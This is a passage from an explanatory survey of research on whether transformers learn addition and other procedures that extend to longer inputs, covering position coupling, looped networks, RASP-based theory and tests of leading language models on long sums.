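Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method at the same time in *Position Coupling*. They pad the shorter number with zeros and reverse only the answer, so the example becomes 653 + 049 = 2070. Digits in the same column then share a position number. If the digits of 653 get positions 6, 7 and 8, so do those of 049, and the digits of 2070 get 8, 7, 6 and 5. The units digits 3, 9 and 2 all have position 8. Here too, the numbering starts at a random point during training. The table gives the length up to which the typical one-layer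 model got more than 95% of additions completely right.

| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers added reliably |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits |

The models trained on 30 digits might have handled longer numbers, but the position numbers allowed no test beyond 200 digits. That limit does not explain why the accuracy of the models trained on 10 digits fell below the threshold after 70 digits, since they too had trained positions for 200-digit numbers. If a network carried out addition exactly, its accuracy would not depend on its training length like this. One possible cause is that softmax weights spread out over longer inputs.

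Models with one to five layers did about equally well, and six-layer models did slightly worse on long sums. Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper networks find shortcuts that work only at the training lengths. They also prove that a single layer with coupled positions is enough, in principle, to add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of the network's vectors.

### Using the same layers again

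A carry can pass through every column of a sum, as in 99,999 + 1, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers to process it. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on longer inputs without more parameters. After each pass, the network adds the original input back in, which keeps the digits available. McLeish and colleagues combined loops with Abacus embeddings and raised average accuracy outside the training range, on numbers of up to 100 digits, from 92.9% to 99.1%.

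Without marks for the columns, looping is much less reliable. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained a looped block of three layers on binary additions with fewer than 20 digits and tested it on 20 to 60 digits. They trained 32 networks for each way of choosing the number of loops. Some looped networks stayed accurate on considerably longer numbers, while others that were just as accurate within the training range failed soon beyond it. Ordinary transformers with 3 or 60 layers also became much less accurate soon beyond that range.

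| Number of loops in training | Average accuracy on 20 to 60 digits, best loop count | Average accuracy, network's own stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% |
| one per digit | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| one per digit, plus or minus up to 5 at random | 30.9% | 29.6% |
| learned by the network | 45.0% | 39.2% |

The middle column counts a sum as solved if any permitted number of loops gives the right answer. Nobody could use that rule in practice, because it requires knowing the answer, but it shows how often the network produces the right answer at some point. A network trained with varying numbers of loops has to give the right answer at several different loop counts, which makes it less sensitive to when it stops. Even with learned stopping, average accuracy stayed above 90% only up to 30 digits.

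Kuo and colleagues conclude that looped networks can often represent a computation that works on longer inputs, but that training doesn't reliably select it. Consistency across runs doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In a sequence-copying task, letting the network learn when to stop looping made the runs more alike but lowered their average accuracy to 43.2%, from 68.7% with one loop per symbol.

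### What pretraining adds

The networks with column marks and loops all started from random parameters, whereas a pretrained model has already been trained on text containing many numbers. *Attend or Perish* compares these two starting points using the same architecture, Llama 3.2 1B. One version was pretrained and then fine-tuned, and the other was trained only on the task. Every task used single characters as tokens.

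| Task | Pretrained, in range | Pretrained, outside | From scratch, in range | From scratch, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting upward | 100% | 65.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Long addition | 96.9% | 1.6% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Long multiplication | 86% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Reversing a string | 95.8% | 53.8% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Replacing letters according to a key | 100% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Tracking changes to stored bits | 100% | 99.2% | 68.8% | 50.2% |

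Counting upward, in which the model continues from 234 with 235, 236 and so on, allows the fairest comparison. Both the pretrained network and the one trained from scratch learned it perfectly inside the training range, but only the pretrained one had any success outside it. The network trained from scratch scored zero on addition, but this means little because it had hardly learned the task. In the task with stored bits, the answer is always 0 or 1, so 50.2% is about what guessing would give.

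*Attend or Perish* also measured how much attention went to the tokens needed for each next step. On counting, the share fell from 41% inside the range to 15% outside it in the model trained from scratch, but only from 44% to 38% in the pretrained one. Pretraining seems to have helped the model keep attending to the right tokens. But the comparison is imperfect, because the pretrained model also received instructions and worked examples in its prompt, which the other did not. Numbers outside the fine-tuning range were also hardly new to a model pretrained on ordinary text, so its training range for counting was wider than the fine-tuning range.

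Pretrained models also make more orderly errors on longer sums than models trained from scratch. In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models to add numbers with up to 10 digits. On longer numbers, the fine-tuned pretrained models often dropped the extra digits and added the rest. Given 83,186,863,480 + 3, one model ignored the final 0 and answered 8,318,686,351. Given 39,682,995,318 + 2, it dropped the 8, added 2 to the rest and then added 1 more, apparently for the carry from 8 + 2. A model trained from scratch answered 26,350,789,807 + 1 with 2,635,079,091, as if it had dropped the 7 and added the 1 in three columns. These are individual cases the researchers picked by hand, but they suggest that fine-tuned models can apply parts of the addition method in the wrong place.

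One test comes close to separating larger values from longer inputs. The model's tokens hold up to three digits each, so a 10-digit number such as 8,748,392,297 takes four tokens (8, 748, 392 and 297), and so does an 11-digit number. The fine-tuned model generalized to new values, getting 90% of additions right when one number had 11 digits and the other at most 8. It failed at new lengths, and its accuracy quickly fell to 0 when a number needed a fifth token.

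This success, however, is less impressive than it looks. The other number had at most 8 digits, and so at most three tokens, which left nothing to add to the unfamiliar first token of the 11-digit number. The model only had to copy that token and occasionally add a carry.

Pretraining has a clearer effect on how fast models learn within the training range. After training on 1,000 examples of 15-digit addition, Nogueira and colleagues' pretrained T5 was right 97.6% of the time in base 19 and even more often in bases 2, 3 and 10. The same network without pretraining scored zero in all four. Sums in base 19 are very rare in ordinary text, so the model can't have been recalling answers. It had apparently learned something from pretraining that helps with digits in general, though this test included no numbers longer than those in training.

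### Several faults behind one score

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) broke the failure on longer numbers down into separate faults. The study began with a tiny one-layer transformer trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056. Each column of a sum involves two digits and either a carry or no carry, which makes 200 possible cases, all of which were in the training data. The model therefore needed no new addition facts for three-digit numbers.

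A model trained on short numbers can fail on longer ones even when their values stay the same. When Shintani added a leading zero to each number in the same sums, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell from 92% to 0.08%. It stayed near zero with simplified versions of position coupling and digit-based embeddings, which mark each digit's column. Only training on both layouts helped much, raising accuracy on the new layout to 44%. Cho and colleagues had far better results with position coupling, but their models were trained on sums of many lengths. Column marks may be of little use to a model trained on only one layout.

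Models that could read the new layout then made a different mistake. In the training sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1 and equals the carry from the tens, so a model can get all 10,000 sums right by writing that carry in the hundreds place. For 289 + 173 = 462, this rule gives a 1 in the hundreds place instead of a 4. The model scored the carry much higher than the correct digit, and more training on familiar sums did not change this. Training on examples aimed at the mistake reversed it. On the two easier sets of three-digit sums, the leading digits were then right 56% to 69% of the time, up from almost never.

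Fully correct answers were still rare, at 3% to 5%, because the model put wrong final digits after the right leading ones. Shintani then added examples that taught the final digits together with the correct leading digits, which raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, depending on the type of sum. The same amount of other training gave an accuracy of 31% to 42%.

When a somewhat larger network got the leading digits right but the answer wrong, the tens digit was the only wrong digit at least 95% of the time. It tended to be too low when the tens produced no carry and too high when they did. Examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on the hardest sums, those above 999, from 66% to 82%.

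Shintani's repairs locate the faults, but they also added new kinds of sums to the training data, so the final scores don't measure extrapolation from two-digit numbers. The mistake in the hundreds is a memorized regularity in the strict sense, since it fits every training example and fails when an addend has a hundreds digit. The failure on the extra zero is different, because a model that had learned every column sum correctly could still fail this way if it looked for the digits in the wrong places.

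Researchers often hold back a random fifth of the examples and test the model on those, but that test would have revealed neither problem. Shintani found that a simple program scores 100% on such a test by looking up each column among the remaining examples.

### Systems that stay exact

Two systems from 2026 do extrapolate without errors. The one in Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, is not a transformer. It is a small network that moves around a grid, somewhat like a pupil working on squared paper. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. Its memory is a vector h, and the symbol x that it reads selects the matrix A[x] that updates this memory:

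h_t = A[x_t] h_(t−1).

Two further sets of matrices determine what the network writes and where it moves.

Papazov and colleagues trained the network on records of a hand-written program carrying out the school method on the grid. The records showed every symbol the program read, every symbol it wrote and every move it made. They left out the program's internal states, so the network had to learn what to remember from one step to the next.

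After training on 250 demonstrations of decimal addition with numbers of at most 3 digits, the best networks made no mistakes on numbers of up to 5,000 digits, the longest tested. Adding two numbers of 5,000 nines each takes the network about 50 million steps, all of which must be correct. Networks trained to multiply numbers of at most 5 digits could multiply numbers of up to 1,000 digits. Success depended on the training schedule, and some runs did worse. Two older kinds of network that also update a memory step by step matched these results on binary numbers.

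The length of the numbers matters so little here because the network moves between distant digits step by step, without having to connect them directly, and the grid stores what it writes along the way. Each decision in a 5,000-digit sum is therefore similar to one in a 3-digit sum.

Papazov and colleagues also extracted finite tables of rules from trained networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that these tables correctly add and multiply numbers of any length. The proofs extend to the networks themselves only under assumptions about the networks' numerical stability, which the researchers supported with experiments.

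The second system is a looped transformer that Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*. It evaluates expressions with brackets, such as ((2 + 3) * 4), and keeps only the last digit of each result. On every pass, the network keeps a running total that rises by one at each opening bracket and falls by one at each closing bracket, so the total is highest in the innermost brackets. It calculates what is inside them, puts the result in their place and starts again. In the example, (2 + 3) becomes 5, then (5 * 4) becomes 0, and the network stops because no brackets are left.

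Ito and colleagues trained networks of this design, with 280 to 4,416 parameters, on expressions with one or two levels of brackets. Training succeeded in 28 of 30 runs across arithmetic, logic and operations on lists. The successful networks solved every test problem with 3 to 30 levels, some of them more than 40,000 tokens long.

On arithmetic, where guessing gives 10%, the accuracy of standard looped transformers with the same training fell to between 10% and 23% at three levels and to at most 5% at ten. These figures come from few networks, because only one run in five for each positional encoding had learned the arithmetic training problems well enough to count. On logic, where guessing gives 50%, most runs learned the training problems, but accuracy still fell to between 50% and 61% at three levels.

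This system never handles larger numbers, because every intermediate result in its arithmetic is a single digit. Longer expressions only require more of the same small calculations. Ito and colleagues point out that the design does not directly support long addition with carries and needs brackets around every operation.

### Helping a model find the procedure, or building it in

A network's success on longer inputs may be due as much to its designers as to its training, and the remedies differ widely in how much the designers supply. Reversed answers and loops contain no step of the school method. They make a general procedure easier to learn or carry out, but the network still has to find it. Abacus embeddings and position coupling supply one step, lining up the columns, and leave the single-digit sums and carries to training. Their results are good evidence that a transformer can learn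 those remaining steps from short examples and apply them to numbers several times as long, but not that it can discover the columns by itself.

Language models have to work out from ordinary text how the digits belong together. With position coupling, a person has to decide for each task which tokens should share a position. Abacus embeddings need less human input, since the software only has to recognize where a number begins, and McLeish and colleagues also used them for multiplication and sorting. But they rely on numbers being written backwards, which is rare in ordinary text.

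Ito and colleagues built the plan of the calculation into their system. The network always counts, finds the highest total, evaluates that part and repeats. During training, it has to learn which symbols raise and lower the count, how information moves within a bracket and what each single operation gives. The perfect scores at 30 levels are therefore stronger evidence about the design than about what transformers learn from examples. The standard looped transformers had to find the plan themselves and failed to do so.

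The grid network of Papazov and colleagues has no such plan for addition. The same kind of network also learned to multiply and to run other programs. It learns its procedure from demonstrations that spell out every action, whereas most of the transformers in these experiments saw only sums and their answers. Papazov and colleagues justify the extra information with Gold's 1967 theorem that no learning method can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone. The theorem concerns all computable functions at once, so it does not rule out learning addition from sums and answers.

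Even complete demonstrations of short sums are consistent with more than one set of rules. Papazov and colleagues built a faulty set of rules for binary addition that reproduces every demonstration with up to 3 digits but stops too early on longer numbers. The faulty rules need 14 internal states, compared with 11 for the correct ones. Networks with 22 or 33 states had enough states for the faulty rules, yet five of the six set-ups that used these sizes passed the tests with 5,000 digits. It is still unclear why training so often settled on the rules that work for longer numbers.

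## Which procedures can a transformer learn in a form that works at every length?

Researchers have a partial theory of which tasks transformers can learn to solve at every length. A transformer may be able to carry out a procedure and still fail to learn it. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. A transformer with the right weights can compute parity, but Hattie Zhou and colleagues found in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that trained models did no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer than those in training.

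Weights that work at one length may also fail at another. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that for some tasks, longer inputs require a larger network or larger weights. If training favours simple solutions, it will find one for these tasks that works only up to the training length. A theory of length generalization therefore has to cover expressivity (whether suitable weights exist), learning (whether training finds them) and uniformity (whether the same weights work at every length).

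### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer layer can do. Some operations change each item of a sequence separately, as a feed-forward network does. Another works like attention: it selects positions by a comparison, such as "all positions with the same symbol as this one", and averages the values at those positions. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

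Some RASP programs are hard to learn or need different weights for each input length. Hattie Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version called RASP-L. Its variables are eight-bit integers, which have only 256 values. Programs can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them.

*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on other inputs. The paper claims only that the program's existence predicts success, not that the trained network contains the program.

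### Copying and parity

A short program can copy a string of distinct symbols. Suppose the model has to copy "a c d b" and has written "a c". It finds the c in the original string and writes the symbol after it, d. The same steps work for a string of any length, and models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly.

The program fails if symbols can repeat. In "a b a a b", the three a's are followed by b, a and b, so finding an earlier a does not determine what comes next. The model has to compute how much it has copied and find the same place in the original, which takes arithmetic with positions. Models trained on strings made from only two symbols did not generalize to longer strings.

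Parity fails for a different reason. A person could read the string from left to right and switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1, but this takes one step per symbol, and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. A transformer could instead process all the symbols at once. If attention gives every position equal weight, the result is the share of 1s, which is 0.75 for 1101. That is enough to decide whether 1s are in the majority, because the threshold is 0.5 at every length. But parity flips with every additional 1, which raises the share by 0.1 in a string of 10 symbols and by only 0.001 in a string of 1,000. A ReLU network of fixed size has a limited number of bends, so its output can't flip often enough when strings get long.

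Addition in ordinary digit order combines these difficulties because it requires arithmetic with positions and carries across many columns. Addition does have a short RASP-L program when the digits are reversed and the columns are marked.

### How well does the conjecture predict?

In the original experiments, models generalized on four tasks with short programs (counting, finding the most frequent symbol, copying distinct symbols and sorting) and failed on three that lacked them. But the researchers had chosen these tasks. *Beyond Memorization* (Cheng, 2025) used software to combine RASP-L operations into 1,382 tasks on strings of 0s and 1s, then trained transformers on up to 30 tasks from each of seven levels of complexity. The models' accuracy was 100% at the training lengths and 0% at other lengths. In 13% of cases, the model wrote the right output and then failed to stop.

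These results are strong evidence that a short program is not enough, but weaker evidence against the full conjecture. Cheng's software kept the shortest program among those whose outputs always matched. There could be an even shorter program that gives the right answers at the training lengths, which ran from 21 to 30, but not at other lengths. In Hattie Zhou and colleagues' counting experiments, starting the training lengths at 1 was crucial, and models trained on a single length did not generalize at all. The conjecture is also difficult to refute because checking its condition on training data requires finding the shortest program that fits the examples, which is probably intractable.

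*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that a transformer will easily learn a program just because it is short. A large network with random initial weights mixes many computations together, which may make even a short program hard to find.

### Programs that count

RASP-L was never fully formalized, which makes it hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) instead uses an extended version of C-RASP, a language whose programs work by counting. A program can count the positions so far that have some property, add or subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with logic. For example, it can check whether brackets balance by testing that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two counts are equal at the end. The extended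 version can also look back a fixed number of places and distinguish positions in a repeating cycle, such as odd and even ones.

Some very simple tasks have no C-RASP program. Suppose the letter a turns a switch off, b turns it on and e leaves it alone. The switch ends up on after "a b e" and off after "b a e". Both strings contain each letter once, so letter counts alone can't determine the switch's final state. Huang and colleagues prove that more elaborate counting doesn't solve this task, or parity, at every length.

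For tasks that do have a program, they prove that an idealized learner will eventually generalize. For each n, this learner considers the transformers that are right on every input of up to n/2 tokens. It picks one with the lowest complexity, or very close to the lowest, by a measure that includes the number of layers, the size of the weights and the numerical precision. Beyond some n, every transformer it picks is right on all inputs of up to n tokens. This happens because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms to consider, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length. Once training covers all those lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

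Real training uses a sample of inputs and doesn't search for the simplest network, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. Still, whether a C-RASP program exists for a task predicted the results of real training well. Huang and colleagues examined 17 sets of strings defined by simple rules, found programs that recognize 13 of them, and proved that no program recognizes the other four. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols succeeded on strings of 101 to 150 symbols for the 13 sets with a program and failed for the other four. However, the researchers had chosen the training settings by checking performance on strings of up to 100 symbols.

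*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient way to decide whether any given regular language (a set of strings that a machine with finite memory can recognize) has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, transformers again generalized to longer strings on the languages that have such a program and failed on the others.

No C-RASP program can add numbers of arbitrary length. Huang and colleagues show that in the transformers covered by their theory, the computation on the second half of an input needs only about C log N bits of information about the first half, where N is the length of each half and C is a constant that depends on the network. If C is 10, this is about 100 bits for 1,000 symbols, far too few to copy an arbitrary string of 1,000 binary digits. Addition includes copying as a special case, since 4,812 + 0 = 4,812. The proof does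 not rule out the successful systems with Abacus embeddings or position coupling, because they number the digits in a way that the theory doesn't cover.

### How long do the training inputs have to be?

The theorem guarantees that some training length is enough but does not give that length. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) estimates it for networks with one or two layers. The paper shows that a short string can stand in for a long one. For example, a network that only averages its input gets the same result from 6,000 ones and 4,000 zeros as from 6 ones and 4 zeros. Two such networks that agree on all short strings must therefore agree on long ones.

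For one-layer networks with limited precision, a sufficient training length is of the order of the larger of these two terms:

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε².

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one, |Σ| is the number of different symbols and ε is the permitted error. L depends on the size of the weights, while Δ and τ describe how the network uses positions. Doubling the number of symbols multiplies the second term by 64. These are upper limits, so a much shorter training length may be enough in practice.

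#### Why no general formula exists

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, March 2026) proves that no algorithm can take a limit on the size of a C-RASP program and return a training length that guarantees generalization. This holds even for programs of depth two, in which one count can depend on another. In the worst case, the training length needed grows faster than any computable function of the program's size.

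The proof represents equations as strings. The numbers of x's, y's and z's in a string are the values of three variables. To represent x · y = z, a C-RASP program accepts only strings that start with the x's and continue in blocks, each with one y and as many z's as there are x's. A string with two x's and three blocks has three y's and six z's, so it represents 2 · 3 = 6. Extra marker letters let the program check each block by counting.

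A program can represent any system of polynomial equations in whole numbers by joining strings of this kind. It accepts at least one string exactly when the equations have a solution. There is no computable limit on the necessary length, because a computer could then find out whether any such system has a solution by checking every string up to that limit. Matiyasevich showed that no algorithm can do this for all such systems, which answered Hilbert's tenth problem.

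The result applies to transformers with two or more layers whose attention is precise enough to take every position into account, however long the input. It holds even if the training data includes every string up to the training length and the learner fits them all perfectly. It concerns perfect accuracy at all lengths, so it doesn't rule out a guarantee of high accuracy or of success up to a given length.

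The result also doesn't rule out transformers learning general procedures. For any one task with a C-RASP program, the idealized learner of Huang and colleagues succeeds once its training inputs reach some finite length, but there is no general way to calculate that length from the program's size. For restricted classes, such as C-RASP programs of depth one, Chen, Ma and Li had already found computable limits in 2025.

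Yang and colleagues show that a computable limit does exist if the network also rounds to a fixed number of bits inside attention, but that this limit grows exponentially with the size of the network. For example, the rule "accept any string with at least 1,000 a's" can't be told apart from "reject everything" on strings of fewer than 1,000 symbols. A one-layer network with p bits of precision can apply such a rule with a threshold of 2^p, which is over 65,000 for 16 bits.

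#### Longer examples or more of them

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, also took the number of training examples into account, again for networks with fixed precision. They compare the trained network with a correct one by means of a machine that reads the input and moves through a series of states without ever returning to an earlier one. Let C be an upper limit on the number of moves, s the number of different symbols and K the maximum training length. With N random training examples, the error rate on longer strings is very likely to be at most

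ρB / (N · a).

B grows with the size of the networks, and ρ is s/(s − 1). The quantity a is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s.

Suppose s is 2 and C is 10. For training strings of fewer than 10 symbols, a is 0 and the formula gives no guarantee. At 10 symbols, a is 1/1,024, and at 20 it is about 0.59, so doubling the length from 10 to 20 improves the guarantee as much as using about 600 times as many examples. At 30 symbols, a is 0.98, so making the strings even longer adds almost nothing. In Henry and colleagues' experiments, longer training strings could also improve accuracy more than a larger number of short ones.

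### Looking for the program inside the model

A model that is right on 150 symbols may still go wrong on 1,000, so researchers have also examined what trained models compute. *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, starts from a RASP-L program for a task and looks for the program's intermediate results inside the model. In the copying program, one such result is the place where the current symbol occurred before. For several algorithms, linear probes could read the intermediate results from the model's activations, the vectors it computes along the way.

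A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also intervened on the parts of the activations that the probes read. They found that high accuracy depended on those parts. A behavioural test can't provide this evidence, because two models may give the same answers at every tested length while computing them differently. The interventions show that the model needs the same information as the general program, but not that it combines this information in the same way or would still do so on much longer inputs.

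Probing for a program requires knowing which one to look for. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs without that knowledge. They rewrote small trained transformers as very large programs in a dialect of RASP, then removed the parts that made little difference to the output. They accepted a simplified program if it matched the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

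This method often recovered short, readable programs from models that generalized to longer inputs. These included the program that copies by looking up the previous occurrence of a symbol. The method failed on models that did not generalize, which may have relied on something more complicated than a short program. But the method assumes that a simpler operation can replace layer normalization. That replacement tended to work for the models that generalized, so some of the failures on the other models may be due to the method.

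### New lengths and new symbols

C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet, with the same symbols in training and testing. Numbers written in digits meet this condition, so in this theory a larger number is just a longer string.

Hattie Zhou and colleagues' counting task shows how a model can generalize to longer sequences without handling any new numbers. Given two numbers, such as 2 and 5, the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it counted through 100 numbers almost perfectly. But each number was a single token, and the training sequences started and ended anywhere between 0 and 155. The model could therefore have memorized which token follows each number, which would not help it count past 155.

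*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends C-RASP to alphabets that grow between training and testing. The transformers in the study checked whether a list of actions reaches a goal, and the test plans could involve more objects than any plan in training. In the extended language, a program can check whether two object symbols are the same or a fixed number of places apart in the numbering. This is enough to check, for example, that a robot picks up a ball before dropping it. On the kinds of problem where the theory predicts success, models trained on plans of up to 100 actions generalized to plans of up to 200.

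Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) apply the same extension to written reasoning in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They prove that, with a fixed alphabet, written steps do not extend the guarantee beyond problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. But an idealized learner can learn to simulate any computer program at every length if it has an unlimited supply of "signpost" tokens, which mark places much as letters mark the columns of a sum.

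New symbols still need trained vectors, and Sarrof and colleagues suggest training these by randomly shifting the numbering, as with Abacus embeddings. Being able to check whether one symbol comes three places after another also doesn't enable a program to add the amounts that two symbols stand for. For arithmetic, the theory therefore covers larger numbers only when they are written in familiar digits, and even then it gives no guarantee for ordinary addition.

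## How well do leading language models calculate with very long numbers?

Large language models often add numbers of 20 digits or more correctly, although no theorem guarantees that a transformer can learn ordinary addition at every length. Memory alone can't explain this accuracy, because there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far more than any training text could contain. The models must be doing some kind of calculation, and their mistakes on long numbers give clues about what kind.

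### Additions of up to 100 digits

In February 2026, Bie and colleagues at Google published a systematic test of addition. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers of that length, which gave 10,000 sums for each model to solve. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 27B, all from 2024 or 2025. The grading was lenient, since it ignored commas and accepted a reply with several numbers if one of them was correct.

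The accuracy of all six models fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, though models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, the only set-up that avoided the decline. It usually computed the sum with a short Python program. It still made some errors, either because it didn't run a program or because it copied the result wrongly.

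The models were told to write just the answer, which ruled out written steps in the reply. However, models such as GPT-5 can reason in hidden text before they reply, and Bie and colleagues do not report how much hidden reasoning they allowed. The scores may therefore mix sums that a model answered directly with sums it worked out first.

### Shifted numbers and wrong carries

Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds digits from the wrong columns. For example, 555555 + 123456 = 679011, but if the second number slips one place to the right, the model in effect computes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

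The other kind of error is a wrong carry at a column that adds to 9 or 10. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units add to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes a 3 in the tens place. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units add to 10, and a model that fails to carry writes a 2 in the tens place. Bie and colleagues call these columns "close carries". The table gives the share of each model's errors that fit either description.

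| Model | Errors from misalignment or close carries |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were wrong carries, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were mostly misaligned numbers. Some models also often wrote answers that were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits.

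At first sight, these errors look like occasional slips in a general procedure. An answer with one wrong carry usually has nearly every digit right. Lining up the numbers incorrectly makes most digits wrong, but that single mistake explains all of them.

However, the wrong carries fit the school method less well than they seem to. In the models' answers, wrong carries in columns that summed to 9 or 10 were much more common than any other combination of column sum and error. Someone who adds from right to left and sometimes forgets to carry could forget after a 17 as easily as after a 10, and would have no reason to carry after a 9.

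One possible explanation is that a model writing from the left has to predict each carry. If two digits add up to 9, they produce a carry only if the column to their right does. A model with only a rough estimate of the lower columns' sum would get most carries right and go wrong mainly in these borderline cases. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that off-by-one errors cluster in these cases and attributes them to noise in the model's internal estimate of the carry.

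### Why GPT-5 does better at every third length

GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, especially on long numbers. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so an 18-digit number fills exactly six tokens. A 19-digit number has one digit left over for a seventh token, and a 20-digit number has two. Bie and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more likely to make mistakes when a number ends in one of these short tokens.

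This differs from the problem that Singh and Strouse found, in which the answer's tokens do not line up with the question's. This misalignment happens when the sum has one more digit than the numbers being added, which is true of about 60% of random pairs at any length, so it can't explain why every third length is easier. Both numbers in each sum also had the same length, so their tokens always lined up with each other.

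Misalignment errors also rose and fell in cycles of three digits for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which group digits in threes. When these two models misaligned the numbers, they most often shifted them by three places, or one whole token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which use one token per digit, showed no such cycle and typically shifted the numbers by one place, which is also one token.

The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so grouping digits into larger tokens may help a model keep track of its position in a number, as long as all the groups are the same size.

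### Do the errors strike at random?

If wrong carries are the only errors and occur independently, the formula for a procedure with occasional slips applies, and a model gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of error at each close carry.

A column has 100 possible pairs of digits. If no carry comes in from the right, 10 of these pairs add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10. If a carry does come in, the two counts swap. Either way, 19% of columns are close carries, so n is about 9.5 for a 50-digit sum and 19 for a 100-digit sum. With p at 1%, chosen only for illustration, expected accuracy is about 91% at 50 digits and 83% at 100.

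Bie and colleagues tested this model on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have 75 digits. They excluded answers with other kinds of mistake, set p to match each language model's overall error rate, and checked where the first wrong carry occurred. If errors are independent, the chance of exactly i correct close carries before the first wrong one is p(1 − p)^i. The results were often close to this formula, most clearly for Gemma 3 27B. Several language models were less likely to err at the last close carry than the formula predicts, which fits their higher accuracy on the final digits.

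*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It tested leading models on tasks that repeat one simple operation many times, with ten problems in each prompt and all tools switched off, so any reasoning had to be the model's own. The tasks included addition and letter replacement, in which the model replaces every letter of a string with the next one in a 13-letter alphabet. The table shows estimates, from a 2026 revision of the study, of the length at which each model got half of the problems completely right.

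| Model | Addition | Letter replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 digits | 21 letters |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 244 digits | 16 letters |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 digits | 10 letters |
| Grok 4 | 73 digits | 55 letters |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 167 letters |

If each digit carried the same independent risk of error, a model that was right half the time at 344 digits would be right 71% of the time at 172 digits and 25% at 688. The measured accuracy stayed high for longer and then fell faster. Hou and colleagues could reject a constant error rate for all 19 combinations of model and task. They describe the accuracy at length N by the formula

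exp(−β · N · α^(N − 1)),

in which β is the basic error rate and α measures how much that rate grows with length. At α = 1, the errors are independent, but every fitted value was above 1. Other formulas with a similar drop fit the data about equally well, so the exact shape of the decline remains uncertain.

The two studies are compatible if the risk of an error at each step is roughly constant within a sum but higher in longer sums. Bie and colleagues compared sums with the same number of close carries, so their test could not detect a rise in this risk with length. They also excluded misalignment from this test, whereas Hou and colleagues counted every wrong answer.

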